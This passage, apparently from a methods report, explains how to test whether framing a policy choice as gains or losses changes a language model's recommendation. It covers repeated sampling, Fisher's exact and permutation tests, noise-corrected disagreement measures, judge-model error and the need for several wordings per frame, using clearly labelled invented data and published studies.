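Faulty paraphrases can exaggerate sensitivity too. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet. A paraphrase asked for the "geographical location" instead of the city, and the model's answer, "Sudan's confluence", was marked wrong because the expected answer was still Khartoum. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped under paraphrase, but also that some of its machine-written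 paraphrases had added or lost information.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Hua and colleagues give good evidence that the instructions around a question barely affect a model's average score, as long as the marking accepts different forms of reply. Romanou and colleagues changed the question itself, as does anyone who rewords a description of the licensing rule. Marking is unlikely to explain GPT-5's lower scores on their paraphrases, because the requested answer format did not change. But their evidence on wording is thin, because they ran each prompt only once and the other models' scores fell little.

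### Are newer models steadier?

The clearest evidence that accuracy stays steady across prompts comes from a law school admission test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared eight models under three conditions: no extra instructions, an expert persona, and a fixed answer format. On 1,037 questions, no model's accuracy differed significantly between conditions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy was equivalent to within two points in every comparison. However, these two models got about 98% to 99% of the questions right, which left little room for a prompt to make a difference.

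GPT-5 was less steady in Brittlebench, where it ran with minimal reasoning and got 74% right. The difference between the two results could come from the reasoning, the difficulty of the questions or the type of alteration. In a separate test on Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning helped a little. The average loss from the most damaging word-level changes fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points when the model wrote out its steps.

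Size also seems to help, though not reliably. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work on 11 classification tasks in which larger models were more robust. In *Brittlebench*, the quotation marks that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points lowered GPT-5's by less than one. But a review, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, the largest model in its family, and notes that instruction-tuned models still do worse on unfamiliar phrasings. Another review, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), argues that newer models no longer need carefully chosen examples but remain sensitive to phrasing, requested output format and available tools.

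Better grading may explain some of the apparent gains in steadiness since 2023. When Hua and colleagues returned to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 14 points when graded by the fixed rule and 1.8 when graded by the judge, so the older model was much steadier than it had seemed.

On this evidence, the best recent models are fairly resistant to changes in layout, but it is unclear whether they are as resistant to changes in wording. The newest commercial models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025.

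### From right answers to advice

These studies mostly measure accuracy, and the licensing rule has no equivalent measure. The more useful result for advice is that prompt changes, like serving noise, have the most effect when the model was already close to choosing a different answer.

The reason is that the leading option loses its place only if the drop in its own score plus the rise in a rival's score is at least as large as the original gap between them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves this for image classifiers, but it holds for any list of scores. Suppose that "adopt" scores 2.0 and "reject" 1.6, as in the earlier invented example, and that a new wording lowers the score for "adopt" by 0.25 and raises the score for "reject" by the same amount. "Reject" now leads by 0.1, and at temperature 1 the probability of "adopt" drops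 from 60% to 47.5%.

In two experiments, the answers that changed tended to be those the model was less sure of. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small edits to French test questions and divided the answers that six models had originally got right into quarters by the gap in probability between the top two options. In every model, the quarter with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit of demographic bias, swapped the order of the options. Average confidence was lower for answers that flipped than for those that stayed the same in 79 of 82 combinations of model and dataset.

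A model can be accurate and still change its answers often when questions are reworded. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about medical images. On one dataset, its accuracy was 78.7%, but rewording changed 74% of its predictions. Further training cut that share to 13%, though the model still tended to change its answer when it spread its probability more evenly between the options.

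Exam questions probably contain fewer of these close calls than requests for advice do. When a question has a right answer, training can push the model's probabilities toward it, and a capable model ends up strongly favoring one option on most such questions. A policy choice that depends on values has no right answer, so its leading options may well be closer in probability. The GPQA result fits this explanation, since Gemma-2's correctness varied most on the hardest questions, but those questions still had right answers, and none of these experiments tested advice directly.

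The argument also depends on how the model divides its probability between answers, not on whether people disagree about the question. Post-training can leave a model giving the same answer almost every time to a question that divides the public, and a small change of wording would then have very little effect. When the model reasons before answering, the final gap in probability between the answers is a poor guide to the effect of wording, because a changed word may already have altered the reasoning.

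Irrelevant text can also push answers in a consistent direction, which a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) measured the "yes" score minus the "no" score in models that handle both images and text, before and after adding irrelevant text. The new gap was roughly a × (old gap) + b, with the same a and b across questions. When b is negative, the added text pushes every answer toward "no", and the weakest "yes" answers flip. An incidental phrase in one version of the licensing prompt could push recommendations toward "reject" in the same way. To tell such a push from a framing effect, a tester needs several wordings of each frame.

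## How can one test whether a framing changed the recommendation?

The null hypothesis is that both frames give the same distribution of recommendations. If that is true, any gap between the two sets of answers is sampling noise. The tester samples the model repeatedly under each frame and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that noise alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against the null hypothesis, but the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

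### Counting "adopt" under two frames

Suppose that the model recommends adopting the licensing rule in 12 of 20 runs under "prevents 60" and in 7 of 20 under "lets 40 happen" (all data on the rule are invented). The gap is 25 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, starts from the 19 "adopt" answers among the 40 runs. If the frame makes no difference, those 19 answers are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40. The chance that exactly 12 of them land in the first group is

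C(20,12) × C(20,7) / C(40,19) = 7.4%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the chances of 13, 14 and so on brings the total to 10.2%. A gap of the same size in the other direction is equally likely, so p is about 0.20. Noise would produce a gap this large in roughly one test out of five.

With 60 and 35 "adopt" answers out of 100 runs per frame, the gap is still 25 points, but p falls below 0.001. The extra runs also narrow the approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap, from between −5 and 55 points with 20 runs per frame to between 12 and 38 points with 100. The smaller test is compatible with both no framing effect and a very large one, so it doesn't show that the effect is zero. A tester who wants a clearer answer has to plan for enough runs.

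The tester should fix the number of runs in advance. If the framing has no effect, someone who checks the p-value after every few calls and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 will still find one far more than 5% of the time. Calls should also alternate between the frames, to guard against model drift.

A significant result shows only that two exact prompts have different response distributions. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small open model whether the statistician R.A. Fisher was great, running each prompt 168,700 times. The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time when his name was spelled "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time when it was spelled "R.A. Fisher". The p-value was practically zero, so a trivial change in wording can be enough to produce a tiny p-value.

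### A permutation test for three or more recommendations

The licensing prompt allows three recommendations, and the count of "adopt" answers ignores movement between the other two. If one frame gave 12 "adopt", 7 "reject" and 1 "uncertain", and the other gave 12, 1 and 7, a test on "adopt" alone would find no difference. Total variation distance takes in all three options. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Here are the earlier 40 answers, now split three ways:

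| Recommendation (invented data) | "prevents 60" | "lets 40 happen" | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 25 points |
| Reject | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 5 points |
| Uncertain | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 30 points |

The total variation distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.30) = 0.30. A permutation test then finds out how large this distance tends to be when the frame labels mean nothing:

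1. Put all 40 answers in one pool, which holds 19 "adopt", 11 "reject" and 10 "uncertain".
2. Shuffle the pool and deal it into two groups of 20, ignoring which frame each answer came from.
3. Compute the total variation distance between the two groups. One shuffle might give 10, 5 and 5 against 9, 6 and 5, a distance of 0.05.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles whose distance is at least 0.30, and compute p = (1 + count) / (1 + number of shuffles).

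On these data, about 1,235 of the 9,999 shuffles would reach 0.30, so p is about 0.12. The added 1 counts the real arrangement, which is also one of the possible arrangements, and keeps p from being zero. With only 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.01.

Shuffling needs no formula for the distribution of the answers, but it does need the answers to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping answers between the groups wouldn't change the probability of the data. Independent repeats under fixed settings satisfy this. If the model changed partway through the test, the tester can shuffle the answers from before and after the change separately.

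The tester should choose the measure of distance before seeing the answers, because trying several and reporting the lowest p-value would overstate the evidence. The common chi-squared test gives more weight to changes in rare answers, so it yields a p-value of about 0.08 on the same table, where "uncertain" was rare under one frame.

### Why the raw distance misleads

It is tempting to skip the test and report the distance itself as the size of the framing effect. But two finite samples almost never match exactly, and a distance can't be negative, so noise always pushes it upward. If the true probability of "adopt" is p under both frames and the tester makes n runs per frame, the expected gap is roughly

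2 × √( p(1 − p) / (πn) )

For p = 0.6 and n = 20, this comes to about 12 points, although the frame has no effect at all.

| Runs per frame | Expected distance, adopt 60%, reject 40% | Expected distance, adopt 60%, reject 30%, uncertain 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |

(Both frames have the same true distribution in every row.)

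This bias distorts comparisons. A model with 20 runs per frame would seem more than twice as sensitive to framing as the same model with 100. The bias also favors models whose answers vary little between repeats. With 20 runs per frame and a true "adopt" rate of 95% under both frames, the expected gap is only about 5 points, so ranking models by raw distance would partly rank them by how much their answers vary.

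### Subtracting the disagreement that noise produces

Comparing pairs of answers gives a measure without this bias. Let p_i be the probability of recommendation i under one frame and q_i its probability under the other. An answer from the first frame and an answer from the second agree with probability Σ p_i q_i, so

cross-frame disagreement = 1 − Σ p_i q_i

Two repeats of the first prompt disagree with probability 1 − Σ p_i², and two repeats of the second with probability 1 − Σ q_i². The average of these is

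mean same-frame disagreement = 1 − ½ Σ p_i² − ½ Σ q_i²

Subtracting the mean same-frame disagreement from the cross-frame disagreement leaves

½ Σ p_i² + ½ Σ q_i² − Σ p_i q_i = ½ Σ (p_i − q_i)²

The excess disagreement is therefore half the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. With only two options, a shift of d in the probability of one means a shift of −d in the other, so the excess is d².

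If the true "adopt" rates under two framings are 0.60 and 0.35, and "reject" is the only other answer, two answers from different framings disagree with probability 1 − (0.60 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65) = 0.53. Two answers from the same framing disagree with probability 0.48 for the first framing and 0.455 for the second, a mean of 0.4675. The excess is 0.0625, which is the square of the 0.25 difference between the adopt rates.

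A tester can estimate the framing effect by comparing how often answers disagree across frames with how often they disagree within a frame. The within-frame rate compares each answer with every other answer from the same frame, but not with itself, since an answer always agrees with itself. Suppose 12 of 20 answers are "adopt" in one frame and 7 of 20 in the other, and the rest are "reject". The cross-frame disagreement is 0.53, and the same-frame rates are 0.505 and 0.479. The cross-frame rate exceeds their average by 0.038, which is equivalent to a shift of about 19 percentage points, compared with 25 in the raw counts. With 60 and 35 out of 100, the equivalent shift is 24 points because there is less noise to remove.

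When a frame has no effect, these estimates average zero over many tests, so some must be negative. For example, ten "adopt" answers out of 20 under each frame give an excess of −0.026. A tester who averages over scenarios should keep negative estimates, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

The squared scale is easy to misread. A shift of 20 points raises disagreement by only four points, which is why the tester could learn so little from a pair of single answers in the earlier example with rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Zhang and colleagues' disagreement rates of 34.32% across frames and 7.12% between repeats leave an excess of 27.2 points, which is not the share of answers the frame changed. If all the movement was between two options, and the repeats covered both frames equally, a typical shift was about √0.272, or 52 points. Shifts that large are plausible at the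 temperature of zero they used, where a small push can replace one near-certain answer with another.

### Several scenarios

A result for the licensing rule doesn't show how the same model handles a carbon tax, so tests usually cover many scenarios, each in both frames. The tester compares the frames within each scenario before averaging, which keeps differences between scenarios out of the comparison. For example, a model may recommend a seat-belt law in 95% of runs and a ban on a new technology in 20%, but that gap is not a framing effect.

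Suppose a tester runs six scenarios 100 times under each frame, and the "prevents" frame changes the share of "adopt" answers by +25, +20, +15, +5, +5 and −10 points, an average of +10. If the tester pools all the runs, comparing 600 answers with 600 gives a p-value below 0.001. A paired t-test, which treats the six changes as six observations, gives about 0.11. The pooled test shows only whether these six scenarios together show a shift. To generalize to other policy questions, the tester needs to account for the variation between scenarios. With only six scenarios, and changes ranging from −10 to +25, the effect on a new scenario is very uncertain.

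Resampling whole scenarios also respects this structure. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on testing the effects of altered prompts, describes a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the collected data. Each draw takes as many prompt pairs as the dataset has, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all, but both members of a pair stay together. After 1,000 draws, the spread of the averages shows how much the overall figure depends on which prompts are in the set. In a framing test, all the repeats for a scenario under both frames would stay together. With as few as six scenarios, this method tends to understate the uncertainty, and the paired t-test is safer.

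The tester also has to decide whether the direction of a change matters. If the frame raises "adopt" by 25 points in one scenario and lowers it by 25 in another, the average change is zero even though the advice changed in both. Averaging the excess disagreement would detect this, because squared differences can't cancel. *Compared to What?* likewise uses one test for the size of a change and a regression to test whether the change has the predicted sign.

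Testing every scenario separately raises the risk of chance findings. With 20 scenarios, no true effects and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value here must be below 0.0025.

### Repeated sampling in a pricing experiment

Wadi and Fredette (2025), in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used repeated sampling to test language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull a later estimate toward it. They told 16 models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that their social security number ended in 95 or in 15, asked whether they would buy a product for that many dollars, and then asked for the most they would pay. A control group got no number. The six products included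 coffee pods and a docking station, and the researchers planned to collect 100 responses for each combination of model, product and condition.

Even without an anchor, the standard deviation of the stated price was over 20% of its average for some models and products, and as high as 44%. Across all responses, the average price was about $46 in the control group, $32 higher with the high number and $16 lower with the low one. The correlation between the number and the price averaged 0.70, compared with 0.39 in the human experiment that Wadi and Fredette copied.

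This is good evidence that an irrelevant number can move many models' answers by more than sampling noise would. It doesn't test framing in the sense of two equivalent descriptions, because the anchor adds a number to the prompt. The average also hides large differences between models, with a correlation above 0.99 for GPT-4.1 mini and close to zero for GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 2 70B.

The main analysis treats all 27,876 responses as independent observations, like the pooled test above. The hundred repeats measure each model's price for coffee pods precisely, but the study still covers only six products. This matters most for the paper's claim that newer models price products less accurately than older ones. For Anthropic, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but an overloaded server cut Sonnet's data collection short at 888 responses. Sonnet's results cover three products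 and Haiku's cover six, so an apparent difference between generations could come from the difference in products. It would have been fairer to compare the two models on the three shared products and treat each product as one unit.

### When the advice is in prose

Every method so far needs a label for each answer, but users often get several paragraphs of advice instead. When there are thousands of answers, researchers commonly use a judge model to label them, like the one Hua and colleagues used to grade benchmark answers.

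A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of true "adopt" answers that it labels "adopt", and its specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship between the true rate θ and the rate p that the judge reports:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

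Take a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8, and true "adopt" rates of 60% and 35%. The judge would report 62% and 44.5%, so a true gap of 25 points shrinks to 17.5. Solving the equation for θ recovers the true rates, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To estimate the judge model's error rates, the tester needs people to label a sample of the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the final confidence interval must include the uncertainty from both that sample and the main test.

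If the judge's errors are the same under both frames, they weaken the test without creating false effects. But an answer to the "lets 40 happen" prompt is likely to repeat words like "lets" and "happen", and a judge may read these as opposition to the rule. If the true rate is 60% under both frames but the judge's sensitivity drops to 0.8 for the second, the reported rates are 62% and 56%, a six-point difference caused entirely by the judge. To address this, researchers can estimate the error rates separately for each frame and hide the original prompt from the judge.

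The wording of a judge's own instructions also affects its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges the same ten questions under two equivalent prompts, with 20 trials each. The wording changed how often the judges contradicted themselves, and for several questions it changed the majority verdict. Borderline questions were affected most, and borderline answers such as "adopt after a pilot" are the most important ones to judge correctly in a policy test. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which uses a model to code texts for business research, reports that restructuring the clauses of an instruction moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms changed them by only about three points, which was not significant.

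### Framing effects in the judges themselves

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges opposite versions of the same question, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent judge would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The questions covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and whether a response gave real help with a prohibited goal, with 300 to 1,000 items for each.

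Every judge contradicted itself on some items, with average rates from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for the smallest Llama model. Random answers would contradict each other half the time, but a judge can exceed that rate if it tends to say "yes" (or "no") to both versions. The Llama models leaned toward "yes" and OpenAI's models toward "no". A judge's consistency could also vary by task. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4% of grammar items but 71% of toxicity items.

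Hwang and colleagues asked each version once per item and didn't report how often a judge disagreed with itself on the same question. They set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, but some of the 5.8% for GPT-5 could still be noise. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judges' sensitivity to their prompts, cites work on safety judgments that corrects for this noise by counting flips only where they exceed the judge's baseline variation. Noise is much less likely to explain rates of 20% or more in small models at temperature zero. Hwang and colleagues also studied only negated questions, not descriptions that stress gains or losses.

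In a test of the licensing rule, the simplest protection is to rely less on the judge by having the prompt require every answer to end with one of the three labels. The judge then handles only the answers that don't. Where the advice has to stay in free prose, asking the judge to choose among all three labels is better than asking "Does this answer recommend adoption?", because a yes-or-no question invites a general lean toward "yes" or "no". A tester can also code the same answers with two or three judge prompts and check whether the framing result holds.

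### Comparing meanings without labels

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use an embedding model instead of labels. An embedding model is a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

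The tester collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed prompt, and converts each answer into its list of numbers. The tester then computes the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt, which shows how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and does the same for every pair with one answer from each prompt. If the change had no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. Rauba and colleagues measure the difference between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed upper limit.

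A permutation test gives the p-value, using the same formula as before. It repeatedly pools the 2k answers, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes both collections of similarities and their divergence, and counts how often the divergence is at least as large as the observed one. The test has to shuffle the answers, not the similarity scores, because many scores share an answer. With 20 answers per prompt, there are 190 pairs within the original group and 400 across the groups, but they all come from 40 answers, so one odd answer affects dozens of scores. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, assumed that the scores were exchangeable. The 2025 paper drops that assumption because the scores are correlated.

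The method assumes that the embedding model always gives the same list of numbers for the same text, and that pairs of texts people find equally similar have equally close embeddings. If the second assumption fails, the p-value is still valid for testing whether the distributions differ, but the size of the divergence is a poor measure of how much the meaning differs. A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a shift in the similarity scores.

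In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues gave nine models a medical question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected medical roles such as doctor or nurse to leave the answers unchanged and roles such as comedian or child to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, while non-medical roles had one in five of eight model-role pairs. Small models did not show this pattern. For example, three medical roles had a significant effect on Gemma-2-9B, and no non-medical role did.

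Giving GPT-4 the doctor role produced a divergence of 0.22, which was not significant, while the comedian role produced 0.32, which was highly significant. A divergence of about 0.2 was normal in this experiment when the test found no effect, which again reflects the upward bias of raw distances. Anyone who reports the divergence as the size of a framing effect should also report this baseline.

The choice of embedding model can decide the result. Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with four embedding models. With OpenAI's ada-002, no medical role had a significant effect, but with each of the other three, all four medical roles did. The comedian and child roles usually produced the largest divergences, so the rough ordering of roles was more stable than the significance results. Changing the distance measure also changed the result for the doctor role, which was not significant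 under the Jensen–Shannon divergence but highly significant under three versions of the energy distance. In a test with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect at 800 tokens or more, so the method may miss the effect of reframing one sentence in a long policy brief.

The method can also miss a change in recommendations because it measures ordinary variation only under the original prompt. Suppose the model splits evenly between "adopt" and "reject" under one frame and always recommends "adopt" under the other, and that similarity depends only on the verdict. If the first frame is the baseline, about half the pairs within it match, and so do about half the pairs across the frames, so the test misses a shift of 50 points. If the second frame is the baseline, all the pairs within it match but only about half of those across the frames do, so the shift is obvious. A framing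 test has no natural baseline, so a tester should run the method in both directions. The excess disagreement avoids the problem by averaging the variation under both frames. Here it is 0.5 − ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25, the square of the 0.5 shift.

An embedding also captures much more than the verdict. Two answers that discuss the same incidents and costs may have very similar embeddings even though one ends in "adopt" and the other in "reject", and two that both end in "adopt" may have different embeddings because one repeats "prevents" and the other "happen". For a question like the licensing rule, coded recommendations are the better main test. Embeddings are more useful as a second check, for example on whether a frame changes the conditions and warnings that come with the same verdict.

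## How can a framing effect be told from ordinary sensitivity to wording?

Two prompts that differ in frame also differ in words. "Prevents 60 of 100 serious incidents" and "lets 40 of 100 happen" have different verbs and numbers, and either difference could change the recommendation. A significant difference between the two prompts may therefore come from the particular wording rather than the frame, and repeating the prompts more times can't show which. Evaluators can test this by writing several wordings of each frame and checking whether the frames differ by more than the wordings within one frame do.

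### An old mistake about words

Psychologists met this problem in experiments on language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. Suppose people are exactly as good at spelling nouns as verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people and finds that they do better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds that people do better on the verbs. Both results can be statistically significant, and both may hold up when new participants are tested on the same words, because some of those words are easier than others. Each experimenter's mistake is to generalize from the chosen words to all nouns and verbs.

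Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A fixed effect is one that the analyst treats as constant across the whole population, while a random effect varies from one member to the next. The experimenters allowed for variation between people but treated their words as fixed. In a framing test, repeated calls correspond to the people, and sentences correspond to the nouns and verbs. A thousand calls with one sentence per frame measure only the difference between those two sentences, though they measure it very precisely.

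Ball and colleagues found that moving the question within a prompt can change GPT-4's accuracy by more than sampling error would explain. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of mangoes and peaches, with 500 trials for each version of the prompt. One version put the question before the list, and the other put it after. On lists of 20 items, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time with the question first and 76.2% with the list first. The list-first version did better at all five list lengths, by 8 to 31 percentage points, while sampling error on 500 answers is about four points at most.

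Both versions stress the same side of the facts, yet a tester who happened to use one layout for each frame could have reported a framing effect of 28 points. These gaps came from GPT-4, an old model, on a counting task, so they don't show how much a current model's policy recommendations would change. The usual margin of error is still only a lower bound whenever wording also matters, because it covers only the variation the tester sampled, which here was the lists.

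### Several wordings inside each frame

In this invented example, a tester writes four wordings of each frame for the licensing rule and runs each wording 200 times, with "adopt" and "reject" as the only answers.

| "Prevents" frame | Adopt | "Lets happen" frame | Adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| prevents 60 of 100 serious incidents | 68% | lets 40 of 100 serious incidents happen | 40% |
| stops 60 of 100 serious incidents | 55% | 40 of 100 serious incidents still happen | 58% |
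| averts 60 of 100 serious incidents | 61% | does not prevent 40 of 100 serious incidents | 47% |
| heads off 60 of 100 serious incidents | 56% | 40 of 100 serious incidents remain | 55% |
| **Average** | **60%** | **Average** | **50%** |

A tester who wrote only the sentences in the top row would report a framing effect of 28 points, with a p-value far below 0.001. One who wrote only the "averts" and "still happen" sentences would find a difference of three points and probably report no effect. Both results would mainly reflect the choice of sentences. The averages differ by 10 points, which is a better estimate of the framing effect, but it rests on only eight sentences.

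Comparing the 800 answers from one frame with the 800 from the other gives a p-value below 0.001, but this repeats Clark's fallacy because it accounts for the number of calls but not the choice of sentences. The tester can instead shuffle the wordings between the frames, keeping each wording's 200 answers together. There are 70 ways to split eight wordings into two groups of four. In ten of them, including the real one, the group averages differ by at least 10 points, so p is 10/70, or 0.14. These data are therefore weak evidence that the frame matters beyond the particular sentences the tester wrote.

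Most of a prompt, including the background, the question and the instructions for answering, is the same whichever frame describes the rule. The tester can reword this shared text too, and use every version with both frames, which statisticians call a crossed design. If one version of the background makes the model more cautious, it does so under both frames, so comparing the frames within each version largely cancels the added caution.

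The words that carry the frame can't be crossed in this way, because a phrase like "lets 40 happen" belongs to only one frame. These wordings are nested within their frame, so the tester has to sample several for each frame and allow for the variation between them, as in the table. Rewording only the shared text would leave the frame confounded with the words that express it. With four versions of the shared text and four frame sentences for each frame, one scenario needs 32 prompts.

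*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tests social bias using several wordings of each prompt. It reverses the framing of 52 prompts about stereotypes, from positive to negative or the reverse, and paraphrases each version four times, giving five wordings per frame and 520 prompts in all. All eight models tested gave harmful answers more often under the positive frame, by 0.9 to 5.4 percentage points. Averaging over five wordings keeps one odd sentence from deciding the result for a stereotype. To judge whether a gap of a point or two is more than wording noise, a reader would also need to know how much the results varied among the five wordings.

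### Checking that a rewording keeps the facts and the frame

A rewording fails if it changes the facts, because new advice could then be justified. It also fails if it shifts into the other frame, because the wordings of one frame then look more varied than they are. Ball and colleagues warn that intuitions about what should make no difference come from experience with people and are a poor guide to language models. This is a reason to test many wordings, but it doesn't help the tester identify which ones are equivalent.

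It is easier to check that two wordings are equivalent when they use numbers. Zhang and colleagues used software to confirm that the two percentages in each of their pairs added up to 100. Equivalence is harder to check in Lim and colleagues' opening example, which contrasts rewording "men are more rational than women" as "men are more logical than women" with reframing it as "women are more emotional than men". A person can be both very emotional and very rational, so the reframed sentence makes a different claim. In their other example, "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" are equivalent.

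Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, checked rewritten scenarios on a much larger scale. (This is a different group from the Hwang and colleagues who tested judge models.) They started from about 24,000 decisions between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Models then rewrote the scenarios or the options in three ways:

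- "Value-tinted" versions stressed a value, such as security, without naming it.
- "Temporal" versions moved the stress to short-term or long-term consequences.
- "Vivid" versions described an option as an action happening now.

Another model scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on how well it kept the facts, made the intended frame noticeable, avoided openly recommending an option, and read naturally. The researchers retried rewrites that scored below 3 on keeping the facts or avoiding open advocacy, or below 2 on the other criteria, and discarded those that failed again. Three people trained in linguistics scored a sample by the same criteria. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.81 for naturalness but only 0.62 for keeping the facts, the criterion that matters most for a framing test.

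Such a filter can miss changes in meaning, as in two of the paper's own examples that received full marks. In one, the original scenario says that sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might" end human civilization. The security version calls the disaster certain and the sacrifice "the one action that will prevent it". Neither the certainty nor the lack of an alternative is in the original. In the other example, an option to fund a community's immediate needs becomes, in the long-term version, an option to fund its "enduring needs", which is arguably a different budget. A model that changes its answer in these cases may be responding to new facts.

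A stricter check of the licensing prompts would be to show each wording to people who haven't seen the original and ask them how many incidents happen with and without the rule. They could also be asked whether the sentence stresses the incidents that the rule prevents or those that remain. Any wording should be removed if people recover different numbers from it or assign it to the wrong frame. Zhang and colleagues required rewrites of the shared text to keep every number and every fact about the decision, and to add no emotion, recommendation or reason. This rule suits any such test.

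### What different baselines can rule out

Three studies from 2026 each compared the effect of framing with a different baseline. Zhang and colleagues used repeats of the same prompt. Hwang and colleagues used paraphrases made by translating the text into another language and back. Lee, Kum and colleagues, in *Silent Arbitration*, used small changes to one phrase.

Lee and colleagues gave a model prompts that each assigned it two opposing roles, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeker and risk-avoider, with no rule about which took priority. One version told the model it was "both" characters, another listed what it should do "as" each of them, and the last merged the two descriptions without naming the roles. A judge model labelled each answer by whether it took one side, compromised, kept the two views separate or refused. The researchers compared the versions by the total variation distance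 between their label distributions.

| Study and frame | Measure | Between frames | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, gain or loss | Disagreement between pairs of answers, three models | 34.3% | 7.1% (repeats) |
| Hwang and colleagues, value-tinted | Changed decisions, range across three models | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% (paraphrases) |
| Hwang and colleagues, temporal | Same | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% (paraphrases) |
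| Hwang and colleagues, vivid | Same | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% (paraphrases) |
| Lee and colleagues, ways of giving two roles | Total variation distance, range across five models | 0.244–0.339 | 0.023–0.075 (small rewordings) |

A baseline of repeats can rule out only sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues' main result is that the recommendation changed with the frame in 32.4% of cases, but this figure comes from single answers and so includes some noise. The repeat test suggests that noise accounts for only a modest part of it, but the test covered three of the seven models and left out GPT-5, which changed its recommendation in 33.4% of cases. Zhang and colleagues state that they ran every model at a temperature of zero, but OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept that setting, so GPT-5's answers may have varied more than the baseline implies.

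The 7.1% also depends on the temperature. At the temperature ordinary users get, repeats would probably disagree more often, and the same shift in probabilities would produce a smaller excess of disagreement across frames.

Zhang and colleagues rewrote each of 32 scenarios once in a conversational style. The recommendation changed with the frame in 34.2% of cases, against 36.8% with the original templates, and the interval for the difference included zero. This is good evidence that the text around the frame doesn't produce the effect. However, the conversational versions kept the original framing sentence. Gain prompts gave, for example, a 60% chance that the action "will lead to" a good result, and loss prompts gave a 40% chance that it "will not lead to" one. The models might be reacting to the word "not". A loss sentence such as "there is a 40% chance that it will fail" would help to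 test this.

All 240 scenarios use the same pair of sentence patterns, so adding more scenarios can't average out the effects of that wording. If "will not lead to" makes models unusually cautious, it does so in every scenario. The benchmark's neutral prompts allow a rough check, because their wording, "the estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60%", is close to a rewording of the gain frame. The share of cases in which the neutral and gain prompts get different recommendations would estimate wording noise, with some sampling noise mixed in. Zhang and colleagues treat comparisons with the neutral prompts as secondary.

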